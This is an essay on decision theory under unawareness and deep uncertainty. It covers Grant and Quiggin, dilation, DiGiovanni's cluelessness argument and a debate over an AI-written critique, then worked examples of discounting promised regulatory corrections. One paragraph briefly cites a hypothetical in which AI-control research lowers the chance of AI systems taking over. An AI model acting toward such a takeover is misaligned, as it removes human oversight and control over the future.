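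Broad monitoring sometimes detects an effect that nobody predicted. British researchers began measuring ozone over Antarctica in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of destroying it, and their records later revealed the ozone hole. A country that counts births, deaths and wildlife every year is more likely to notice a new harm than one that measures only the effects listed in its permits. But someone still has to choose what to count, and a rise in deaths doesn't show what caused it.

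### Reasoning from past surprises

Planning for a danger that nobody has thought of sounds impossible, and the economists Grant and Quiggin (2012) prove a version of this in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*. In their model, people believe a statement if it holds in every possibility they have considered. Those never include the possibilities they have overlooked, so they can never believe that they have overlooked something.

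Real people do suspect that they have overlooked something, and Grant and Quiggin explain this by induction. A planner who overlooked something important about each of ten earlier dams has reason to think the same is true of the eleventh. Planners can also see other people overlook things and infer that they probably do the same. But someone who has handled many simple problems of one kind without a surprise can reasonably expect none from the next.

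*Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), by the same two economists, uses this reasoning to argue for caution. Here is an example with invented numbers. A project will bring a benefit of 10, and the planner knows of a minor hazard with a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 20. At 40 per cent of such sites the hazard is serious, with a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 200, but the planner has never thought of this possibility. A study costing 1 would reveal which kind of site it is.

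| Plan | Value the planner expects | Real average value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 6 | −8.4 |
| Study the site, and approve unless the hazard is serious | 5 | 2.6 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

By the planner's own figures, the worst plan looks best and the study looks like a waste of 1. More careful arithmetic won't help, because the calculation leaves out the serious hazard. The planner's only reason to choose the study is that they remember earlier surprises.

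Grant and Quiggin compare two rules. The strict one rejects any plan open to bad surprises if there is a safe alternative. Here it rules out the project and even the study, since the planner might pay for the study and then have to abandon the project. The milder rule allows a risky plan that includes a fallback, as long as the most the planner could lose by using the fallback is less than the plan's expected gain if nothing goes wrong. Studying first and rejecting a dangerous site meets that condition. Grant and Quiggin show that the milder rule does better than the strict one if a bad surprise is less likely than not.

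In this model, a promise to monitor a project and stop it if necessary would not count as a fallback, because a planner who skips the study learns of the serious damage only when it happens, which is too late to do anything. A promise to stop is a fallback only if it limits the loss, and it is hard to limit a harm that nobody has imagined. Keeping the step small helps, since a drug that 200 people take will usually injure at most 200 people, although DES also injured people who never took it.

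The model also gives a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a project. Suppose a company keeps the benefit and the public suffers the damage. If the regulator approves projects that nobody has studied, the company has no reason to pay for a study that could only lead to a refusal. If the regulator rejects unstudied projects, the company can get approval only by paying for a study.

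This case for caution requires an alternative that is free of bad surprises. Without one, the strict rule forbids everything, which was Sunstein's complaint about precaution in general. The case also requires that surprises be mostly bad. In scientific research they are often good, and Grant and Quiggin use the same inductive reasoning to defend spending on research whose foreseeable benefits don't cover its cost. The case for caution therefore depends on how similar steps have turned out. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data suggest that surprises in dam and railway projects are usually bad, but people may not agree on which earlier steps were similar to a wholly new technology.

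### Leaving room for "something else"

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, start from the same puzzle: new possibilities always take people by surprise, yet people learn which situations are likely to surprise them. According to a review, their solution is that decision-makers should list the possibilities they know of in as much detail as they can, accept that these may not determine how each act will turn out, and add a catch-all possibility for everything else.

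Suppose officials are considering releasing a foreign beetle to eat an invasive weed. They see a 60 per cent chance that it controls the weed, worth 50, and a 30 per cent chance that it dies out, worth 0. They leave 10 per cent for "something else". If *v* is the average value of a surprise, releasing the beetle is worth 30 + 0.1*v*, so it beats doing nothing if *v* is above −300. The officials can't say what the surprise would be, but they can look at earlier releases of insects and ask whether the surprises were that bad on average. If some of them think *v* is −1,000 and others think it is 0, they will still disagree about the release, but they will know that they disagree about how bad surprises are on average.

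Officials also need a way to revise their beliefs when something surprises them. One proposal, called reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged. The officials thought the beetle was twice as likely to control the weed as to die out, so they would continue to think so. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule because a new possibility can affect all the old odds. If the officials discover that a local wasp might eat the beetle's eggs, the beetle becomes more likely to die out. After a surprise, people may therefore have to rethink a whole monitoring plan, including the triggers for harms they had already foreseen.

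Some choices are almost certain to bring this kind of surprise. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that the principles of rational choice offer no guidance about experiences that transform a person, such as becoming a parent. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, reply that people facing such a choice expect their awareness to grow, and that the principles can be extended to account for that expectation.

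### When a test leaves people less sure

The promise to correct later depends on people learning more as results come in. Good's theorem supports this expectation for an agent with precise probabilities, but when people have only a range of probabilities, a result can widen the range. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman's *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993) shows when it happens.

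Suppose a town council is deciding whether to use a new well. Everyone agrees that the well has a 50 per cent chance of being contaminated. Using a clean well is worth 100 and using a contaminated one is worth −60, so using this well is worth 20 on average. Someone offers the council a free test strip that always reacts correctly, but the label has come off, so the council doesn't know whether blue means contaminated or clean. One engineer is 90 per cent sure that it means contaminated, another is 90 per cent sure that it means clean, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

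The strip turns blue, so the first engineer now puts the chance of contamination at 90 per cent and the second puts it at 10 per cent. If it had turned white, their estimates would have been reversed. Either result replaces the single number they had agreed on with a range from 10 to 90 per cent.

If the council judges each option by the more pessimistic engineer's figures, it will use the well before the test and refuse it afterwards, whichever colour appears. After either colour, one of the engineers will put the chance of contamination at 90 per cent, which makes using the well worth −44. The council can foresee this, so it should be willing to give up as much as 20 to avoid a free test that is never wrong. Yet either engineer, deciding alone, would want the test because it would raise the value of the decision from 20 to 42, though the two would act on the result in opposite ways.

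In the same way, monitoring can turn an agreement into a deadlock if the parties disagree about what the readings mean. The council could avoid this by dipping a second strip in water it knows is clean. It could also decide to use the well whatever the strip shows, but then there would be no point in testing. Officials who plan to monitor a project can likewise check their instruments on known cases, and can agree before the project starts on what each reading would show.

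*Ambiguity and awareness*, by Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, presents a model in which becoming aware of new possibilities generally reduces, rather than expands, the set of probabilities that a person takes seriously.

### Should we leave it to our successors?

Unawareness is hardest to deal with for people who want to do the most good impartially, counting everyone their actions affect, however far away or far in the future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that such people should care mainly about the distant future, because most people who will ever live may live then. They favour preserving options, such as by preventing human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, and leaving our successors money and research. Our successors should know more than we do, so they can correct our mistakes.

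Greaves and MacAskill accept that we are probably unaware of important possibilities. They give the example of an altruist in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future, and who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, but would probably never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a choice can still be reasonable given what people know when they make it, and that a catch-all can stand for the possibilities they haven't thought of.

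Anthony DiGiovanni disagreed in a series of essays in 2025. According to the summary in *Cluelessness*, he concluded that we understand the consequences of our actions too coarsely to justify preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. A catch-all for unforeseen effects doesn't help if nobody can estimate, even roughly, the value of those effects.

DiGiovanni thinks this also applies to preserving options and equipping successors. If some altruists save their money for later, others may copy them and fail to fund something urgent. People who research a strategy may come to find it attractive even if it is bad. DiGiovanni argues that, over the whole future, these seemingly trivial side effects might easily outweigh the intended benefit.

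DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because we have some evidence on both sides and no reason to think that it balances exactly. For example, past technologies have often done unforeseen harm, but people may also be quicker to think of objections to acting than of objections to doing nothing. A slight advantage doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who can't choose between careers in medicine and music usually still can't choose if the music job pays £100 more.

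DiGiovanni uses a distinction from Anni Leskelä to ask separately whether achieving such a plan's aim would make the future better and whether the plan would achieve it. Suppose a country saves a tenth of its income to give its descendants more options. The descendants may use the extra wealth to fight a war. The savings may not even give them more options if the country pays for them by closing its universities.

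In one of DiGiovanni's illustrations, research on keeping AI under control lowers the chance that AI systems take over by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that well-meaning humans shape the future by 1 point. If a future under the AI systems is worth 0.7, the research does good overall when the human future is worth 2, but does harm when it is worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni calls the numbers wild guesses, so the example can't show how likely either result is, but it does show that people need some idea of what later generations will do with their options before they can say that preserving those options is good.

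Jesse Clifton and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects we have no clue about and comparing actions by the rest. A donor could then prefer a charity that saves children from malaria, because its effect on the children is fairly clear. But there are many ways to divide an action's effects into groups, and different divisions may favour different actions.

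In *AMA* (2026), DiGiovanni says we are clueless mostly because we haven't yet developed the theory we need, though he is open to less hopeful explanations. So learning might reduce the problem in principle, even if nobody can yet say which actions would help us learn.

The argument is much weaker against someone with a more limited aim. DiGiovanni accepts that people can often predict well enough to pursue local goals. A health ministry that wants fewer cancers over the next fifty years doesn't need to know how a medicine will affect the next million years. It can still miss something important, as regulators did with DES, but it can look at thousands of earlier medicines to see how often that happens.

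### The Learning Trap

In July 2026 Dan Pandori posted *The Learning Trap*, an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay and its simulations. Pandori chose the line of criticism from several that Claude proposed, then reproduced the results. *The Learning Trap* argues that acting is how people become aware of what they have missed, and tests this claim with three formal models.

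In the first model, an agent chooses 500 times between ten projects and doing nothing. About half the projects are harmful, and trying one gives a noisy indication of its value. An agent with precise probabilities earns about 661 in total. A second agent has only a range of probabilities and picks at random among the options it can't rule out. It earns about 670, a difference small enough to be chance. A third agent has the same range but tries a project only if it looks good even on the most pessimistic probabilities. In 300 runs, it never tries a project, so it earns nothing. It is too uncertain to act, and without acting it gets no evidence that could reduce its uncertainty.

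The second model has a single choice and no feedback. Acting on a best guess in this model does no better than tossing a coin, and the essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The third model is the most relevant to acting now and correcting later. A familiar activity is worth 1 per step. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per step with probability *p*. Otherwise the first try does harm *c*, once, and the agent goes back to the familiar activity. One try is enough to reveal which is the case. Over *T* steps, exploring gains about *T* if the result is good and loses about *c* if it is bad, so it beats abstaining when *pT* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

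*p* > *c*/(*T* + *c*), approximately.

If *c* is 50, the essay puts this threshold at 84 per cent for 10 steps, 34 per cent for 100 and 9 per cent for 500. With 500 steps, an agent who can say only that *p* is between 15 and 90 per cent should therefore explore, because that whole range is above 9 per cent.

DiGiovanni made three objections below the essay. The first is that he never recommended doing nothing. In his view, impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any option, including inaction, and people can decide by other values, such as honesty or compassion. This objection answers much of what the essay concludes from the first model, because the agent who never acts follows a rule that DiGiovanni doesn't defend.

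DiGiovanni also objects that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could change the verdict. In the third model, a single try reveals everything that matters, but an actual explorer may learn ten new things and still miss an eleventh that would reverse the conclusion.

His last objection is that nobody knows the horizon, *T*. If it might be anywhere from 10 to 500 steps, the threshold might be anywhere from 84 down to 9 per cent, and an agent whose range for *p* is 15 to 90 per cent can no longer say that exploring is better.

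Pandori conceded that DiGiovanni doesn't strongly favour inaction, but said that what people learn by acting is itself a reason to act. Pandori thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, namely how clueless people are about the long term and how hard it is to become less so. Pandori asked what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would persuade him that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions. The question is fair, because a view that no evidence could change would be hard to test. But the essay's argument needs support too, since its third model assumes that exploring reveals what matters, and the essay offers no evidence that it usually does.

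### If the harm continues after the explorer leaves

The third model also assumes that the harm can be corrected. The harm appears at once, the agent recognises it and retreats, and the retreat ends it. These assumptions are the first four premises of the act-and-correct argument, apart from the one-off loss *c*.

A small change, which is not in the essay, shows how much depends on this. Suppose the harm continues at *h* per step after the agent has gone back to the familiar activity. A bad result now costs about *hT* instead of *c*, so exploring is better when *pT* > (1 − *p*)*hT*. The horizon *T* appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

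*p* > *h*/(1 + *h*).

With a longer future, the explorer has more time to enjoy a good result, but a bad result also has more time to do damage.

The table compares three harms that each add up to about 50 over 100 steps. The first happens once, the second continues at 0.5 per step, and the third starts near zero and grows by 0.01 per step, as the harm from a slowly spreading pest might. Exploring is better when the chance of a good result is above the figure shown. The figures ignore the one step the agent spends finding out.

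| Horizon (steps) | Harm happens once | Harm continues | Harm grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 500 | 9% | 33% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 33% | 83% |

So the essay's conclusion that a long horizon favours exploring holds only in the first column. If the harm continues, the agent who puts *p* between 15 and 90 per cent never gets a clear answer, because 33 per cent lies inside that range at every horizon. If the harm grows, a longer horizon makes exploring harder to justify.

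Correction can restore the original result if it ends the harm completely. If people stop the harm after a correction lag of *L* steps, the total damage is *hL*, and exploring is better when *p* is above *hL*/(*T* + *hL*). With *h* at 0.5, a lag of 20 steps and a horizon of 500, the threshold falls from 33 to 2 per cent. So the model strongly supports exploring if people can rely on correction, but it can't show that they can.

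Unawareness makes it hard to know in advance which column applies, because explorers can't say how long a harm they haven't imagined would last. But they can explore in ways that make lasting harm less likely. A botanist studying an unknown plant can grow it in a sealed greenhouse, where burning it will end most of the harms it might do, including ones nobody has thought of. If the botanist plants it beside a river instead, its seeds may be fifty miles downstream before anyone notices a problem.

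## How much should a promised correction be discounted?

Anyone who plants an unknown species beside a river is relying on somebody to stop it if it spreads. That prospect is worth something, but less than a guarantee. A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much less.

### What the promise is worth

Suppose a ministry is considering a new wood preservative. If the preservative is harmless, it brings a benefit *B*. With probability *q* it is harmful, and then it costs *L* unless someone corrects the harm. Correction succeeds with probability *s*, costs *K* and leaves a share *ρ* of the loss. Approving the preservative is worth

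(1 − *q*)*B* − *q*[*s*(*ρL* + *K*) + (1 − *s*)*L*].

Let *q* = 0.2, *B* = 10, *L* = 100, *ρ* = 0.2 and *K* = 10. Approval is then worth −12 + 14*s*, which is −12 if nobody will correct the harm and +2 if correction is certain. It is better than doing nothing only if *s* is above 12/14, or about 86 per cent.

The four steps in the earlier example (signal, recognition, response and repair) each had a 90 per cent chance of success, so *s* was only 66 per cent. At that figure, approval loses 2.8. Each step would need about a 96 per cent chance of success for approval to break even.

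Someone who hears "we'll fix it" and crosses out the harm is valuing the promise at 20, which is a 20 per cent chance of losing 100. But even a certain repair costs 10 and leaves a loss of 20, so it is worth only 14. At 66 per cent, the promise is worth 9.2, a little less than half of what it seemed to offer. (If failed attempts also cost 10, it is worth about 8.5.)

### Correction fails where people need it most

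Failures at different steps often share a cause. An office short of money will miss some signals, misread others and respond slowly to the rest. Suppose 80 per cent of ministries are well run, and each step works there 98 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, each step works 58 per cent of the time. Across all ministries, each step still works 90 per cent of the time, but all four steps work together 76 per cent of the time, instead of the 66 per cent we would expect if failures were independent. The figure is higher because the failures are concentrated in the same ministries, where several often affect the same correction.

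But badly run ministries probably also approve more harmful products. Suppose 10 per cent of the products that well-run ministries approve are harmful, compared with 60 per cent for badly run ones, which keeps the average at 20 per cent. Six in ten harmful products then come from badly run ministries, and correction succeeds for only 44 per cent of all harmful products. For a ministry whose quality nobody can judge, approval loses 5.9. The relevant figure is the chance of correction once a product has turned out to be harmful, and an office's everyday record may be a poor guide to that.

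*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes this point about a much larger promise. Some people argue that we should prevent human extinction even if we are unsure whether the future will be good, because later generations could end civilisation if things went badly. The essay replies that people in a terrible future would be very unlikely to have the ability or motivation to do so. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who makes a similar objection but still thinks the ability to decide later has some value.

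A backup also helps less when it can fail for the same reason as the system it backs up. If two monitoring stations each miss 10 per cent of leaks, and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same leak 1 per cent of the time. If half of each station's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of sensors, both miss it about 5 per cent of the time.

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), failures with a shared cause contribute significantly to the breakdown of safety systems. Plant operators often test the backup after a failure, find that it works and argue that the fault was isolated. The NRC doesn't accept this, because the underlying cause may be poor maintenance that could have affected both. Using different equipment helps but may not be enough. At the Sequoyah plant in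 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, according to the NRC's handbook for risk analysts. For the same reason, a second regulator is a weak backup if it relies on the same company's data as the first.

### Is multiplying the steps too pessimistic?

A defender of the preservative could object that anyone can make success look unlikely by listing enough steps. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each give an overall chance of only 35 per cent. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who reason this way tend to forget that the chance at each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones, overlook other routes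 to the same result, and avoid very high probabilities even where these are right.

These are good reasons to choose the numbers carefully, but they don't show that the method is wrong. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time.

The possibility of correction by other routes matters most here. Hospital doctors, not a regulator, noticed the cancers that DES caused, and a geochemist exposed the error about lead. If outsiders might correct the harm when the official route fails, *s* is higher than 66 per cent. But to raise *s* to the break-even 86 per cent, outsiders would have to succeed in 58 per cent of the cases where officials had failed.

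### When correction comes late

The calculation so far treats the residual share, *ρ*, as fixed, but delay usually raises it. A simple assumption is

*ρ* = 1 − exp(−lag/*T*),

where *T* measures how slowly the harm becomes permanent. If *T* is ten years, nearly a tenth of the harm that people could still repair becomes permanent each year. The original 20 per cent then corresponds to a correction lag of about 2.2 years.

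| Correction lag | Share of the loss that remains | Value of approval if correction is certain | Chance of correction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.0 | 67% |
| 1 year | 10% | 4.1 | 75% |
| 2 years | 18% | 2.4 | 83% |
| 3 years | 26% | 0.8 | 94% |
| 5 years | 39% | −1.9 | Impossible |
| 10 years | 63% | −6.6 | Impossible |

If correction takes longer than about 3.6 years, approval is the worse choice even when correction is certain. The median lag for withdrawn medicines was 18 years from launch. On this curve, a lag that long would leave 83 per cent of the loss, though each harm has its own *T*.

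The residual share may also follow a different curve. In a lake near collapse, it may stay close to zero for years and then jump. For a weed or a pest, the loss *L* also grows during the lag, so the table would be too optimistic.

The discount should reflect how long correction takes in harmful cases, which may be longer than average. Tibau and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 3.1 years to convert a cancer drug's accelerated approval to regular approval, but that withdrawals took 3.8 years. The gap was wider among the six breast cancer approvals that Naci, Shahzad and colleagues studied in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025). A final decision took an average of 16 months for drugs that extended patients' lives and 36 months for those that did not.

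### Comparing approval with a study or a trial

Even if approval beats doing nothing, another plan may be better. Suppose the ministry could first commission a study that costs 3, including the delay, and would reveal half of all harms. It could instead run a trial at a tenth of full scale. This would delay full use, losing 2 of the 10 in benefits, but would reveal four fifths of harms. If the preservative is harmful, the trial would also cause a loss of 10, which nobody would repair.

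| Plan | No correction | 66% chance of correction | Certain correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | −12 | −2.8 | 2.0 |
| Study first | −3 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Trial first | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Without correction, the ministry would refuse the preservative even after a clean study, so it would just lose the cost of the study.)

The trial does best in every column because it limits the first loss and depends less on later correction. This result assumes that the trial reveals most harms. At a 66 per cent chance of correction, a trial that revealed fewer than about half of them would be worse than doing nothing. Immediate approval can also do best if delay would lose enough of the benefits. When correction is certain, it beats the trial if waiting for full use would lose more than 4 of the 10 in benefits, as it might with a medicine for an epidemic.

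### When nobody can agree on the chance of correction

Under deep uncertainty, the parties may agree only that *s* lies in a range. Suppose they still accept the other numbers and the ministry must choose between approval and refusal.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is best. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. A break-even test means working out how high *s* would have to be to justify acting, then judging whether there is good reason to think it is that high. Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) recommends such tests when officials can't put a number on a benefit. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of his examples, in which a project has a net gain of $5 million but kills a thousand sea otters. The project fails the test only if an otter is worth at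 least $5,000.

| Range for *s* | Value of approval | Maximin | Minimax regret | Break-even test (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–70% | −7.8 to −2.2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50–95% | −5.0 to 1.3 | Refuse | Refuse | Undecided |
| 80–100% | −0.8 to 2.0 | Refuse | Approve | Undecided |
| 90–100% | 0.6 to 2.0 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The rules can disagree only when the range includes 86 per cent. In the third row, maximin favours refusal because approval might lose 0.8, however much it might gain. Minimax regret favours approval because wrongly refusing could cause a regret of 2.0, and wrongly approving only 0.8. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that critics have objected to maximin since Leonard Savage did in 1951.

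In this example, minimax regret favours approval whenever the midpoint of the range is above 86 per cent, which makes the rule easy to manipulate. With a range of 80 to 90 per cent, it favours refusal. If a company persuades officials to count perfect correction as a possibility, the range becomes 80 to 100 per cent and the rule favours approval, although nobody has shown that correction will work better.

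The break-even test doesn't settle the hardest cases, but people can use it to identify what to argue about. Sunstein (2013), in *Nonquantifiable*, says such tests are most useful when officials can identify lower or upper bounds. For example, if the ministry can show that *s* is at most 70 per cent, it can refuse without knowing the exact figure.

If the ministry can approve the preservative for only some users, minimax regret gives a different kind of answer. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, shows that the share of people who should get something new is

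(best value − present value) / (best value − worst value),

where the best and worst values are those the new option might have. For the third row this is 2.0/2.8, or 71 per cent, and for the second it is 21 per cent. If the parties can't even agree on the chance of harm, the value could be anything from 10 to −100, and the share falls to 9 per cent.

Manski recommends recalculating the share as results arrive. In one example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school, and a new preparatory course might change that to anything from 0 to 4. At first, 32.5 per cent of pupils should take the course. A year later, 90 per cent of those pupils have completed their first year, so the course's average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9 and the share rises to 40 per cent. If the good results continue, the share reaches 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent. In *Adaptive Minimax-Regret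 Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (2007), Manski proposes a similar approach for medicines, allowing limited sales while long trials continue.

This works only if people can divide the step and contain its effects. Half a dam is useless, and Manski notes in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) that large fixed costs can rule out a partial choice. Carbon emissions can't be tested on a tenth of the population, because they affect everyone's climate. The formula also leaves out any correction lag. If harm takes 20 years to appear, four good years should not raise the share to 100 per cent.

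### Finding a base rate

Past promises can narrow the range for *s*. The ministry should look for similar steps that turned out to be harmful, and count how often people corrected the harm in time. If it has only a few cases, it can use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats every value of *s* as equally likely at the start:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2).

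A ministry that has corrected all three of its earlier mistakes would get 80 per cent, still below the break-even point. Five out of five would give it 86 per cent. But its record includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so even a perfect record may overstate how reliably it corrects its mistakes.

Mining provides a base rate for failed predictions. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) checked American mines' predictions against what happened. Before opening, every mine predicted that it would meet water quality standards, according to a summary by Earthworks, the campaign group that supported the study. Of the mines studied in detail, 76 per cent exceeded the standards, and the measures meant to prevent this failed at 64 per cent. This record shows that confident predictions in planning documents are unreliable,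 but because the measures were meant to prevent pollution, it doesn't show how often people cleaned it up afterwards.

The discount also depends on which mines are used for comparison. In *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, Maest, Kuipers and colleagues link the outcomes at 24 of the mines to their geology and distance from water. A company proposing to mine dry ground with little acid-forming rock could fairly ask for a more favourable base rate than one proposing to mine beside a river.

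Base rates for single steps are also useful. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that, by August 2025, 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed the deadline for their confirming trials, compared with 4 of 78 in China. Such records suggest a starting estimate of how likely a promised step is to be carried out. Safeguards such as bonds and independent monitors can justify a higher estimate if they have worked elsewhere.

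### Who should have to show that correction will work?

Regulators often make the proposer prove that a new product is safe. Manski sees no intrinsic reason to treat wrongly adopting something as worse than wrongly rejecting it. He warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that favouring the status quo can stop a society from learning what new policies would do.

In the preservative example, wrongly refusing a harmless product loses 10, while wrongly approving a harmful one can lose 100. The calculation already includes that difference, so a separate presumption against approval would count it twice. But somebody still has to supply the evidence for *s*, and it makes sense to ask the company proposing the product, because it knows the product best and will profit from it.

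A fair rule would start from the base rate and require anyone who wants a different figure to justify it. The company could, for instance, bury a few treated posts and show that its contractors can find the chemical in the soil and remove it. Opponents who think correction is less likely than usual should have to give reasons too. Where people would die waiting, the ministry should help gather the evidence, because a small company's inability to afford a study doesn't make its medicine less useful.

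### Would a heavy discount block useful steps?

Demanding strong evidence of correctability can do harm. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave older Americans 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, compared with waiting for regular approval. About 179,000 patients received the drugs, so each gained about five months on average. A regulator who refused every drug until its confirming trial was complete would have denied patients those years.

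Just three approvals produced 68 per cent of the extra years of life, and 17 per cent of patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. The extra cost to Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, was about 263,000 dollars per year of life gained, well above the usual American benchmark of 100,000 to 150,000. When Naci and colleagues shortened the correction lag by limiting early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirming trial, the cost fell to about 179,000 dollars.

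The discount applies only to the promise of correction, so even a heavy discount doesn't rule out a step that is worth taking without correction. If the preservative's benefit were 30 instead of 10, approving it would be worth 4 even if nobody corrected the harm. Many medicines for dying patients are also worth approving even if nobody corrects their harms later.

The discount blocks steps that would lose without correction, and some of those refusals will be mistakes. If the ministry assumes a 66 per cent chance of correction when the true chance is 95 per cent, it refuses a product worth 1.3. If it assumes 95 per cent when the true chance is 66, it approves one that loses 2.8. With these numbers, trusting the promise too much is about twice as harmful as trusting it too little, though a larger benefit or a smaller loss could reverse the comparison.
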